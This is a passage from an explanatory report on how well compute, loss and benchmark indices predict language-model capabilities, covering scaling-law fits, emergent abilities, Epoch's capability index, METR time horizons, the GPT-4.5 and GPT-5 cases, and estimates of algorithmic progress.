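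Some of the irregularity may come from the tests themselves. One of the tasks in Gadre's study consists of 230 multiple-choice questions from an American law-school admission test, and a model that guesses could score anywhere from about 19% to 31%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an argument by Rylan Schaeffer and others that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict because it depends on which option the model ranks first. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong option 28%, while a larger model gives the same two options 36% and 40%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer (1.02, down from 1.20) but gets the question wrong.

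Inverse scaling can reverse. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition that collected examples of larger models doing worse. The task asks a model to judge a decision by what the person knew at the time and ignore how things turned out. GPT-4 did well, even though earlier models had got worse at the task as they grew and extending that trend would have predicted a poor result.

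The choice of text for measuring loss can also change which training data looks better. To compare models trained on different collections of text, developers need to measure their loss on the same text, called the validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two collections drawn largely from the web. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when C4 was the validation text, because RedPajama models reached high scores at a higher loss than C4 models did. C4 looked better when the validation text was samples of 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the two collections looked equally good with C4 as the validation text, but C4 looked much better with the programming languages.

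Each comparison used the same models and scores, and only the loss on the horizontal axis changed. The results probably differed because RedPajama contains a lot of program code, while C4 contains very little. A model trained on C4 has to be much larger, or train for longer, to reach a given loss on code, and by then it has also become better at understanding English. A developer could therefore spend its whole training budget on the wrong text because of a seemingly minor choice about which text to use for measuring loss.

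Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared Gadre's results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project that trained models on similar text. Three of the ten tasks scaled differently in the two projects. On CommonsenseQA, the score changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in the second project's, where the questions had more answer options. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together for one to appear.

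The BoolQ result is a reason to be cautious about the 39% figure. One of the models in Gadre's study had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The largest Llama 3 model used more than 6,000 times as much compute. Some tasks without a trend at the smaller scale probably have one over a wider range, and models have surely reached the ceiling on others since. The figure is still a problem for forecasters, because it describes the small, cheap models that developers use to make forecasts.

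### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to breakthrough scaling. It defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted it. GPT-3's score on a test of short arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jump came at about 10²³ FLOP. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

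Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers drew the wrong conclusion from a flat curve. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Chinchilla failed as well. PaLM, a Google model of the same general design, then beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times the compute of the largest models that had failed. Cancelling a larger model because of the flat curve would have been a mistake. But Wei and colleagues also list dozens of tasks on which even PaLM did no better than chance, and the curves for those tasks looked just as flat.

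Wei and colleagues asked whether the scoring creates the jump, as it does in the table of 50-token answers. They measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it was already falling in models whose scores were no better than chance. They still considered the scoring an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. They also couldn't predict from the loss at what scale a jump would come.

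In 2023, Schaeffer and others generalized the objection, arguing that jumps often reflect the researcher's choice of metric and that a metric that gives partial credit can turn a jump into a gradual improvement. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that this works for some tasks, but cite work by Zhao and others (2025) in which breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists four kinds of task on which partial-credit scores also jumped: modular arithmetic, questions about the chemical elements, translation between French and English, and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

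These exceptions count against the claim that scoring explains every jump, but they don't establish that the models changed abruptly. Researchers often have only a few models spread over a wide range of compute, so a steep but continuous rise between two of them looks the same as an abrupt one. Telling them apart would require training several more models with amounts of compute between those two, which is expensive at the sizes where the jumps occur.

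Even if every jump disappeared under a more lenient metric, customers would still want the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. The argument about metrics therefore helps a developer decide whether to spend more only if the developer can find a measure that improves smoothly in small models and knows how to convert it into the score its customers care about. OpenAI had both for most of HumanEval, but a developer may lack them for a job that no existing model can do.

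### Comparing models trained on the same text

Loss is a much better guide to task performance when the training text stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, or versions of models saved at different points in training. They changed one thing at a time and measured how loss on general text related to loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text shifted this relation substantially, while model size, passage length and most training settings had almost no effect on it.

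The table shows results for models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and Mamba has a very different design. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the Pile is a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on answers to five tests | Loss on MMLU answers |
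|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The two designs give similar results whenever they are trained on the same text. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest average loss on general text, partly because the Pile is one of the five texts in that average, but they are much worse at predicting test answers than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. A buyer who picked the model with the lowest average loss would get a worse model for exam questions.

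For a given training text, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the two losses follow a power law with a floor on each side:

L_task − E_task ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ

If the reducible loss on general text falls as C^(−γ), the reducible loss on the task falls as C^(−γκ). Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss on general text takes about 49 times as much compute. For a task with κ = 2, halving the reducible loss would take only about 7 times as much. So returns to compute can differ a lot between tasks even when a single law describes the loss on general text.

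In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues build on this result by arguing that a researcher who only wants to improve a model's design can compare losses and ignore task scores, as long as the training text stays the same. They checked this with the two arrangements of normalisation layers they had been comparing. On several tests that small models can partly solve, such as the easy version of the ARC science questions, models with equal loss got similar scores whichever arrangement they used. But they warn that changing the training text breaks the relation, so a developer can't use loss to choose which text to buy or collect.

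Frontier developers often change their training text. Meta credits Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data, along with more training. It chose the mixture by training small models on several candidates and forecasting how a large model would do on each, then checked its choice by training a larger model on it. Such checks are useful because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. In another experiment, Meta ended training with a small amount of high-quality mathematics and code, including practice problems written for two mathematics tests. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on the two tests by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the improvement in the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

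Mayilvahanan and colleagues also use the loss on the correct answer rather than task scores. The loss of one of their Mamba models followed the power law on ARC Challenge, but the model never scored above chance. Most of their evidence comes from models thousands of times cheaper than a frontier model, and none of it covers the reinforcement learning that developers now add after pretraining. Frontier models from different companies are trained on different text, so a difference in their losses would be weak evidence of which one is more useful.

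### Learning the curves from earlier runs

If tasks scale in so many ways, no single formula will fit them all. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, with 19.5 million parameters, to make the forecasts. They trained it on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of text. For each new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual words of validation text, then predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

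Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves that Hu and colleagues fitted to each task. The logistic curves had an advantage because they used the true loss at every later point in training, which a developer would normally have to forecast. Using a task's own past scores accounted for about 90% of the reduction in error, and using the probabilities of individual words accounted for the rest. Averaging those probabilities first removed their benefit, which suggests that two models with the same average loss can differ in ways that affect their scores.

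The logistic curves did worst on models unlike those they were fitted to. Their error on the Pythia models and on a 7-billion-parameter model with an unusual design was about four times their error on new runs of familiar models. On MMLU, their error over all the settings was 3.57 points, only slightly better than the 3.87 points from always predicting the average past score, regardless of loss. The network's error was 2.02 points. It also did well on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training.

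A developer would care most about whether such forecasts lead to better choices. Hu and colleagues tested how often each method could pick which of two training runs would end with the higher score on a task, again after seeing the first 20%. The network was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curves 63.7%, while chance would give 50%. The network also predicts a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and the true score fell within that range 77.6% of the time.

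The network's forecasts, with an average error of 2 points, were easier to make than those for GPT-4 and Llama 3. The network extrapolates over a factor of five in compute within a run that has already started, whereas OpenAI extrapolated over a factor of at least 1,000. It can help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but only after the developer has paid for a fifth of it. Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks and on models with up to 12 billion parameters. They note that performance may scale differently on tasks in which a model has to write its own answer. Those tasks include most of the coding and research that customers pay frontier developers for.

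## What released models show about spending and capability

The experiments described so far mostly compare models that one team trained in similar ways. Released models come from many companies, which keep changing their data, designs and training methods, so a higher score may have little to do with extra compute. But released models provide most of the evidence about training runs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

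### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from everything else. They collected results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute with the 6ND rule and fitted this equation:

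ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, equals 0 when y is 50% and turns the S-curve from the previous section into a straight line. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer term captures any lasting advantage of one company, the "secret sauce" of the title, and the model term is whatever remains.

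Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

Dividing any other term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the multiple of compute that would have had the same effect. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last parts of the sample, which is equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. A small developer would have needed 2.3 times as much compute to match DeepSeek and about 60 times as much to match Microsoft. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are much less certain. OpenAI's term is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, and the other two are about as uncertain, so the regression can't establish that any of the three uses compute more efficiently than a small developer.

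### Why compute explains 32% of one thing and 88% of another

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in performance, the developer for 14%, and the model term for 47%. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The figure is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the sample, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part.

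The 32% is low partly because many of the models have similar or identical compute. Mertens and colleagues report that 770 models on their main source, a public leaderboard, are versions of only 211 base models, which other people often adapted with a little more training. They generally gave each version the compute of its base model, so compute can't explain differences between versions of the same base.

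The comparison between the two frontier models is very different because, in the data, GPT-4.5 has about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase, the extra compute adds 2.9, more than the 2.5 difference between their scores. Shared methods and developer advantages add 1.0, and the model term subtracts 1.3. The negative model term means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's. This breakdown of the difference is easier to interpret than the 77% and 88%, because dividing up a single model's score requires an arbitrary starting point.

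Mertens and colleagues also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency among models from the same developer. They pooled the models of ten large developers, subtracted each developer's average, and compared the 90th percentile with the 10th, so the figure doesn't describe two particular models from one firm. The difference is roughly that between scoring 30% and 60% with the same compute, which is enough to decide most comparisons between models of similar size but small next to a factor of 5,000. Some of it has causes other than inefficiency. A model adapted for writing code may do badly on exam questions, and errors in estimating a model's compute also affect the figure.

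### How much the result depends on guesses about compute

Such mistakes could be large. For 16 proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai and described those estimates as very uncertain. They entered GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a comment in the forum thread *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶, about a tenth as much.

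Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 models and found that compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, which they entered at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure matches what the 6ND rule gives if N includes all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but V3 uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The same forum comment gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of their figure, for the pretraining of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. Counting all the parameters may also explain why they found DeepSeek to be the least efficient of the large developers.

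The table shows how much these choices matter. The first and fourth rows use the published inputs. Each of the other rows changes one input and nothing else in the regression.

| Comparison with Llama 2 70B | Increase in compute | Difference in log-odds | Part due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as published | 5,000 times | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5, with the lower compute estimate | 380–760 times | 2.5 | 2.0–2.3 |
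| GPT-4.5, with the slope for larger models | 5,000 times | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, as published | 80 times | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3, counting only the parameters used per token | 4 times | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The result for GPT-4.5 is fairly robust, since compute still accounts for at least 80% of the difference if the true figure was ten times lower. The check with DeepSeek V3 fails, because compute's share falls from about four-fifths to about a quarter. The published breakdown for DeepSeek V3 also contains an error, giving a total difference of 2.5 when the two scores imply 1.8 and the listed parts add up to 1.2.

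The third row uses a separate regression on the 61 larger models from the major developers. Among these, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. Returns may really be lower for larger models, but inaccurate compute estimates would also make the slope look flatter than it is.

On a second benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, compute accounted for about three-quarters of the best models' performance, close to the main result. However, efficiency varied 186-fold among models from the same developer, instead of 41-fold, probably because some models had much more training in mathematics.

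A bigger limitation is that Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data didn't record the compute such models use to work out an answer. When the researchers added these models back, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest influence. Reasoning models now dominate the frontier, and the sample includes no models released after March 2025.

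### One scale for many benchmarks

A single test is also a poor way to follow progress over several years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale by assuming that every score depends on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

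The function σ is an S-curve running from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the known scores. This method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

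Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores mean nothing on their own, but a 10-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

A single capability score can't describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. For two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall ECIs of 166 and 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively.

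The statistics behind the index are also still changing. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced the original fitting method to better estimate the index's uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results now depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. On an S-curve, only an infinitely capable model would score exactly 100%, so Epoch AI has to replace perfect scores with a slightly lower number. The choice of number probably matters most for the best models, because they are the ones with perfect scores.

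### Why dividing points by compute overstates the return

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The best models have also improved steadily, with the ECI record rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If that growth in compute accounted for all of the improvement, five times the compute would add 15 points and ten times would add about 21.

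That calculation includes gains from everything else that improved in the same years. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained four models of different sizes with the same methods and data. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, ten times the compute added about 0.39. That is 9 to 11 ECI points, or about half of the 21.

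| | Gain per year on the original scale |
|---|---|
| Observed at the frontier | 0.55 |
| Expected from five times the compute with the same methods | 0.27 |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for better methods at fixed compute | 0.30 |

The two parts add up to about the observed total, but neither is known precisely. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 a year. They had to assume that compute helps by the same amount at every scale, and they couldn't explain why the Llama 3.1 models gained only about 60% as much from extra compute as the Llama 2 models did.

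Even the 0.27 may be too high, because the models trained with the most compute often weren't the best. Epoch AI points out that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 0.91 above GPT-4. At the Llama rate, tripling the compute would add 0.18, a fifth of that gain.

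This does not contradict the 80–90% from Mertens and colleagues, because the two calculations concern different models. GPT-4.5 improved on its predecessors mainly through a much larger pretraining run, while much of o3's improvement came from reinforcement learning and from reasoning for longer before answering. The share of AI progress attributed to training compute therefore depends on which of these models is the endpoint of the comparison.

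The timing also suggests that something besides training compute was responsible. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, while the training compute of the leading models was growing more slowly than usual. Their method isn't very reliable, since it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. But every model that set a new record in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which is also consistent with a cause other than training compute.

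Plots of benchmark scores against compute can also mislead if they leave out important models. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, shows a clear upward trend on two benchmarks, but notes that the plots omit many of the best models, including o1, because nobody had an estimate of their compute. If the missing models did unusually well for their compute, the trend overstates the effect of compute.

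### Time horizons and their ceiling

ECI points are hard to relate to work that anyone would pay for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how fast the model works.

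METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects such a large increase.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. But according to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model's ECI rises when it improves on several benchmarks that are hard for other models, while its time horizon rises when it succeeds more consistently at longer coding tasks.

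In the fitted relation, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of 0.19 on the capability scale. At the Llama rate, that gain takes about three times the training compute, though the figure ranges from 2.6 to 4.8 times across separate Llama generations. If compute grew fivefold a year, the time horizon would double about one and a half times a year, compared with about three times a year for the frontier as a whole. This estimate is rough because it combines two fitted relations and METR never measured most of the Llama models involved.

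Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend, including whether compute will keep growing.

It will also be hard to check. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Longer tasks are expensive to make because skilled people have to spend days completing each one. So this measure can't currently show how much more the most expensive models can do than the next most expensive ones.

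### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the most debated case. It was very large, and customers found it expensive. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price at $150 per million output tokens, ten times that of GPT-4o. Training it required more computers than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so engineers spread the run over several. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a result that would have been "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

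In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow responds to people who took GPT-4.5 as proof that scaling had stopped working by comparing it with the trend across eight Llama 3 models. Meta released those models within eight months in 2024, so their methods were probably similar. Extending the trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute gives results about the same as GPT-4.5's, or slightly worse.

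The capability scores from Ho and colleagues agree. Ten times the compute should have raised GPT-4's score of 1.60 to about 1.99, and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. However, this comparison assumes that OpenAI's methods did not improve in the two years between the models. If better methods added 0.3 a year, the central estimate, the expected score is about 2.6, well above GPT-4.5's. If they added 0.1 a year, the bottom of the estimated range, the expected score is about 2.2, only slightly above it. So GPT-4.5 is good evidence that extra pretraining still helped, but weaker evidence that it helped as much as it should have.

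It was probably a poor purchase either way, because a cheaper way to improve models had just appeared. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months earlier, scores 2.16 in its strongest setting. Epoch AI estimates that the new training techniques for reasoning let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping later training at $2 million.

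OpenAI took advantage of this with GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks was the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if it had followed the old pattern, in which each generation used about 100 times more compute than the last. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because this would have taken too much time, experimentation and data while competitors were catching up.

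Ho and colleagues rank GPT-5 first, with a score 0.56 above GPT-4.5, which is a year's worth of progress at the usual rate. GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5 and used a smaller training run. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* disagrees with the commentators and politicians who saw the model as a sign that progress was ending. It argues that OpenAI botched the release, but that the "thinking" and "pro" versions were the best models of their kind and that use of OpenAI's models went up.

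Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It estimates that the final run for xAI's Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million, and it expected GPT-4.5's to have cost somewhat less. If those figures are right, a final run uses a tenth or less of a year's research compute. All the comparisons in this section relate capability to the compute in the final run, so they leave out most of what a developer spends on learning how to train a model well. It is also unclear what counts as part of the final run. Epoch AI notes that if a larger model writes training text for a smaller one, the compute behind the larger model arguably counts too.

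### Large budgets without the lead

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025. Epoch AI puts it among the few models with more than three times GPT-4's training compute, but says that it didn't clearly beat other companies' best models on benchmarks. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus calls Meta and Elon Musk's xAI two of the most expensive scientific experiments in history and says that both failed. He describes Meta's latest model at the time as good but not great, and cites Musk's admission that xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding from its foundations.

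These cases count against the idea Marcus attacks, that a company can build a leading model just by buying more chips and data than anyone else. They are much weaker evidence on whether a given company's models improve with compute. To test that, we would compare Behemoth with smaller models that Meta trained in the same way, since rivals' models had different data and methods. A company's budget is also a poor measure of the compute that goes into its models. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

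xAI's record is also better than Marcus suggests. Musk founded the company in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 had a capability score of 2.51, equal to o3's and behind only GPT-5's. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models at the end of 2025 were within about 0.2 of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Money seems to have helped xAI get close to the leaders quickly, but the company didn't pull ahead and still had to rebuild.

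### Models released since September 2026

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra but hasn't published its training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction. Anthropic and Google haven't published training compute for Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models either. Outsiders can see what these models do but can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

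Spending gives a rough indication of how fast training compute is growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If OpenAI had tripled the training compute of its best model between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, its score would have risen by about 5 ECI points at the Llama rate. It actually rose by 16. Either OpenAI's training compute grew far more than its spending, or most of the gain came from better methods and other uses of compute.

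Unlike GPT-4.5, some recent models improved on their predecessors while also becoming faster or cheaper to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a software engineering benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic lowered the price to $40 per million output tokens. These are mostly the companies' own figures, and a lower price doesn't prove that a model cost less to train.

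The companies are close enough that the leader depends on the test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it weak at software engineering. Gemini 4 Carbon leads both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of business workflows.

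None of this establishes that the models can replace an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores of any model.

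## How much progress comes from better algorithms

GPT-6 Astra improved more than a tripling of training compute would explain, and better methods are one likely reason. Researchers call improvement from better methods algorithmic progress. The term covers almost everything about training except the amount of compute, including the model's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and how the compute budget is split between model size and the amount of training text. Many estimates also include better training text, because researchers can rarely measure its effect separately.

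Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute a new method saves. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁰, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by this gain.

Outsiders usually have to infer how much better algorithms contribute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to the way economists estimate productivity. Economists subtract what extra labour and capital explain from the growth in output and call the remainder productivity growth. For AI models, the remainder is the improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain, so it includes any error in the compute estimate. If researchers record a model's compute as 20 times its true value, as may have happened with DeepSeek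 V3, its methods look 20 times less efficient than they are. The remainder also includes progress in data, and the paper cites an argument by Beren Millidge that better data makes up most of what people call algorithmic progress.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that other researchers or they themselves had tested on three standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more every year:

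N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement that best fit the data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at a rate of a + b. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly reductions by factors of 5.3 and 1.8.

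Anson Ho also led the 2025 study behind the ECI, which put the gain from better methods at about 0.30 a year on its capability scale. Ho and colleagues converted this into a saving:

yearly saving = e^(0.30/k)

Here k is the capability gained when compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Its average over three generations of Llama models is 0.168, which implies that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year. Because k is in the exponent, modest differences in k between the generations change this estimate a lot.

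| Llama generation used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

The full range is therefore 1 to 50 times, and a saving of 1 time would mean no progress at all.

The two studies also measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining loss, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and training in step-by-step reasoning, which improved quickly in 2024 and 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates for the whole training process, including 3.5-fold and tenfold improvement a year. These differences compound quickly. Suppose a model took $100 million of compute to train. At constant chip prices, matching it three years later would cost about $3.7 million if methods improve threefold a year, and under $500,000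 if they improve sixfold.

### Matching an old model and beating the best one

Developers may use better methods to match an existing model with less compute or to build the best model so far, and the yearly gain may differ between these goals. The 2025 study's estimate of 6 times a year comes from models that set capability records. When Ho and colleagues followed the models that got the most from their compute at each date, they found 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The ranges overlap too much to establish a difference, but there are reasons to expect one. A developer matching an existing model can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, or train it on text that a larger model wrote. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because including them would attribute to better methods some gains that came from the larger model's compute.

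Researchers can measure how much compute better algorithms save at an old level of performance by comparing two actual training runs. At the frontier, they have to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new record, which is usually far more than any run with those methods used. The result depends heavily on how they extrapolate the old methods' scaling curve.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

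In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the gain. They sought to explain a 22,000-fold reduction in required compute from 2012 to 2023, a figure based on the 2024 study. Using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they ran ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

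| Newer method | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 times |
| Normalising what goes into a layer instead of what comes out | 1.87 times |
| The AdamW procedure for adjusting parameters, instead of a simpler one | 1.67 times |
| A different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 times |

Multiplying the gains measured for separate improvements overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results predicted 3.55 times. An old component can perform worse in a modern model than it did with the components it was designed for.

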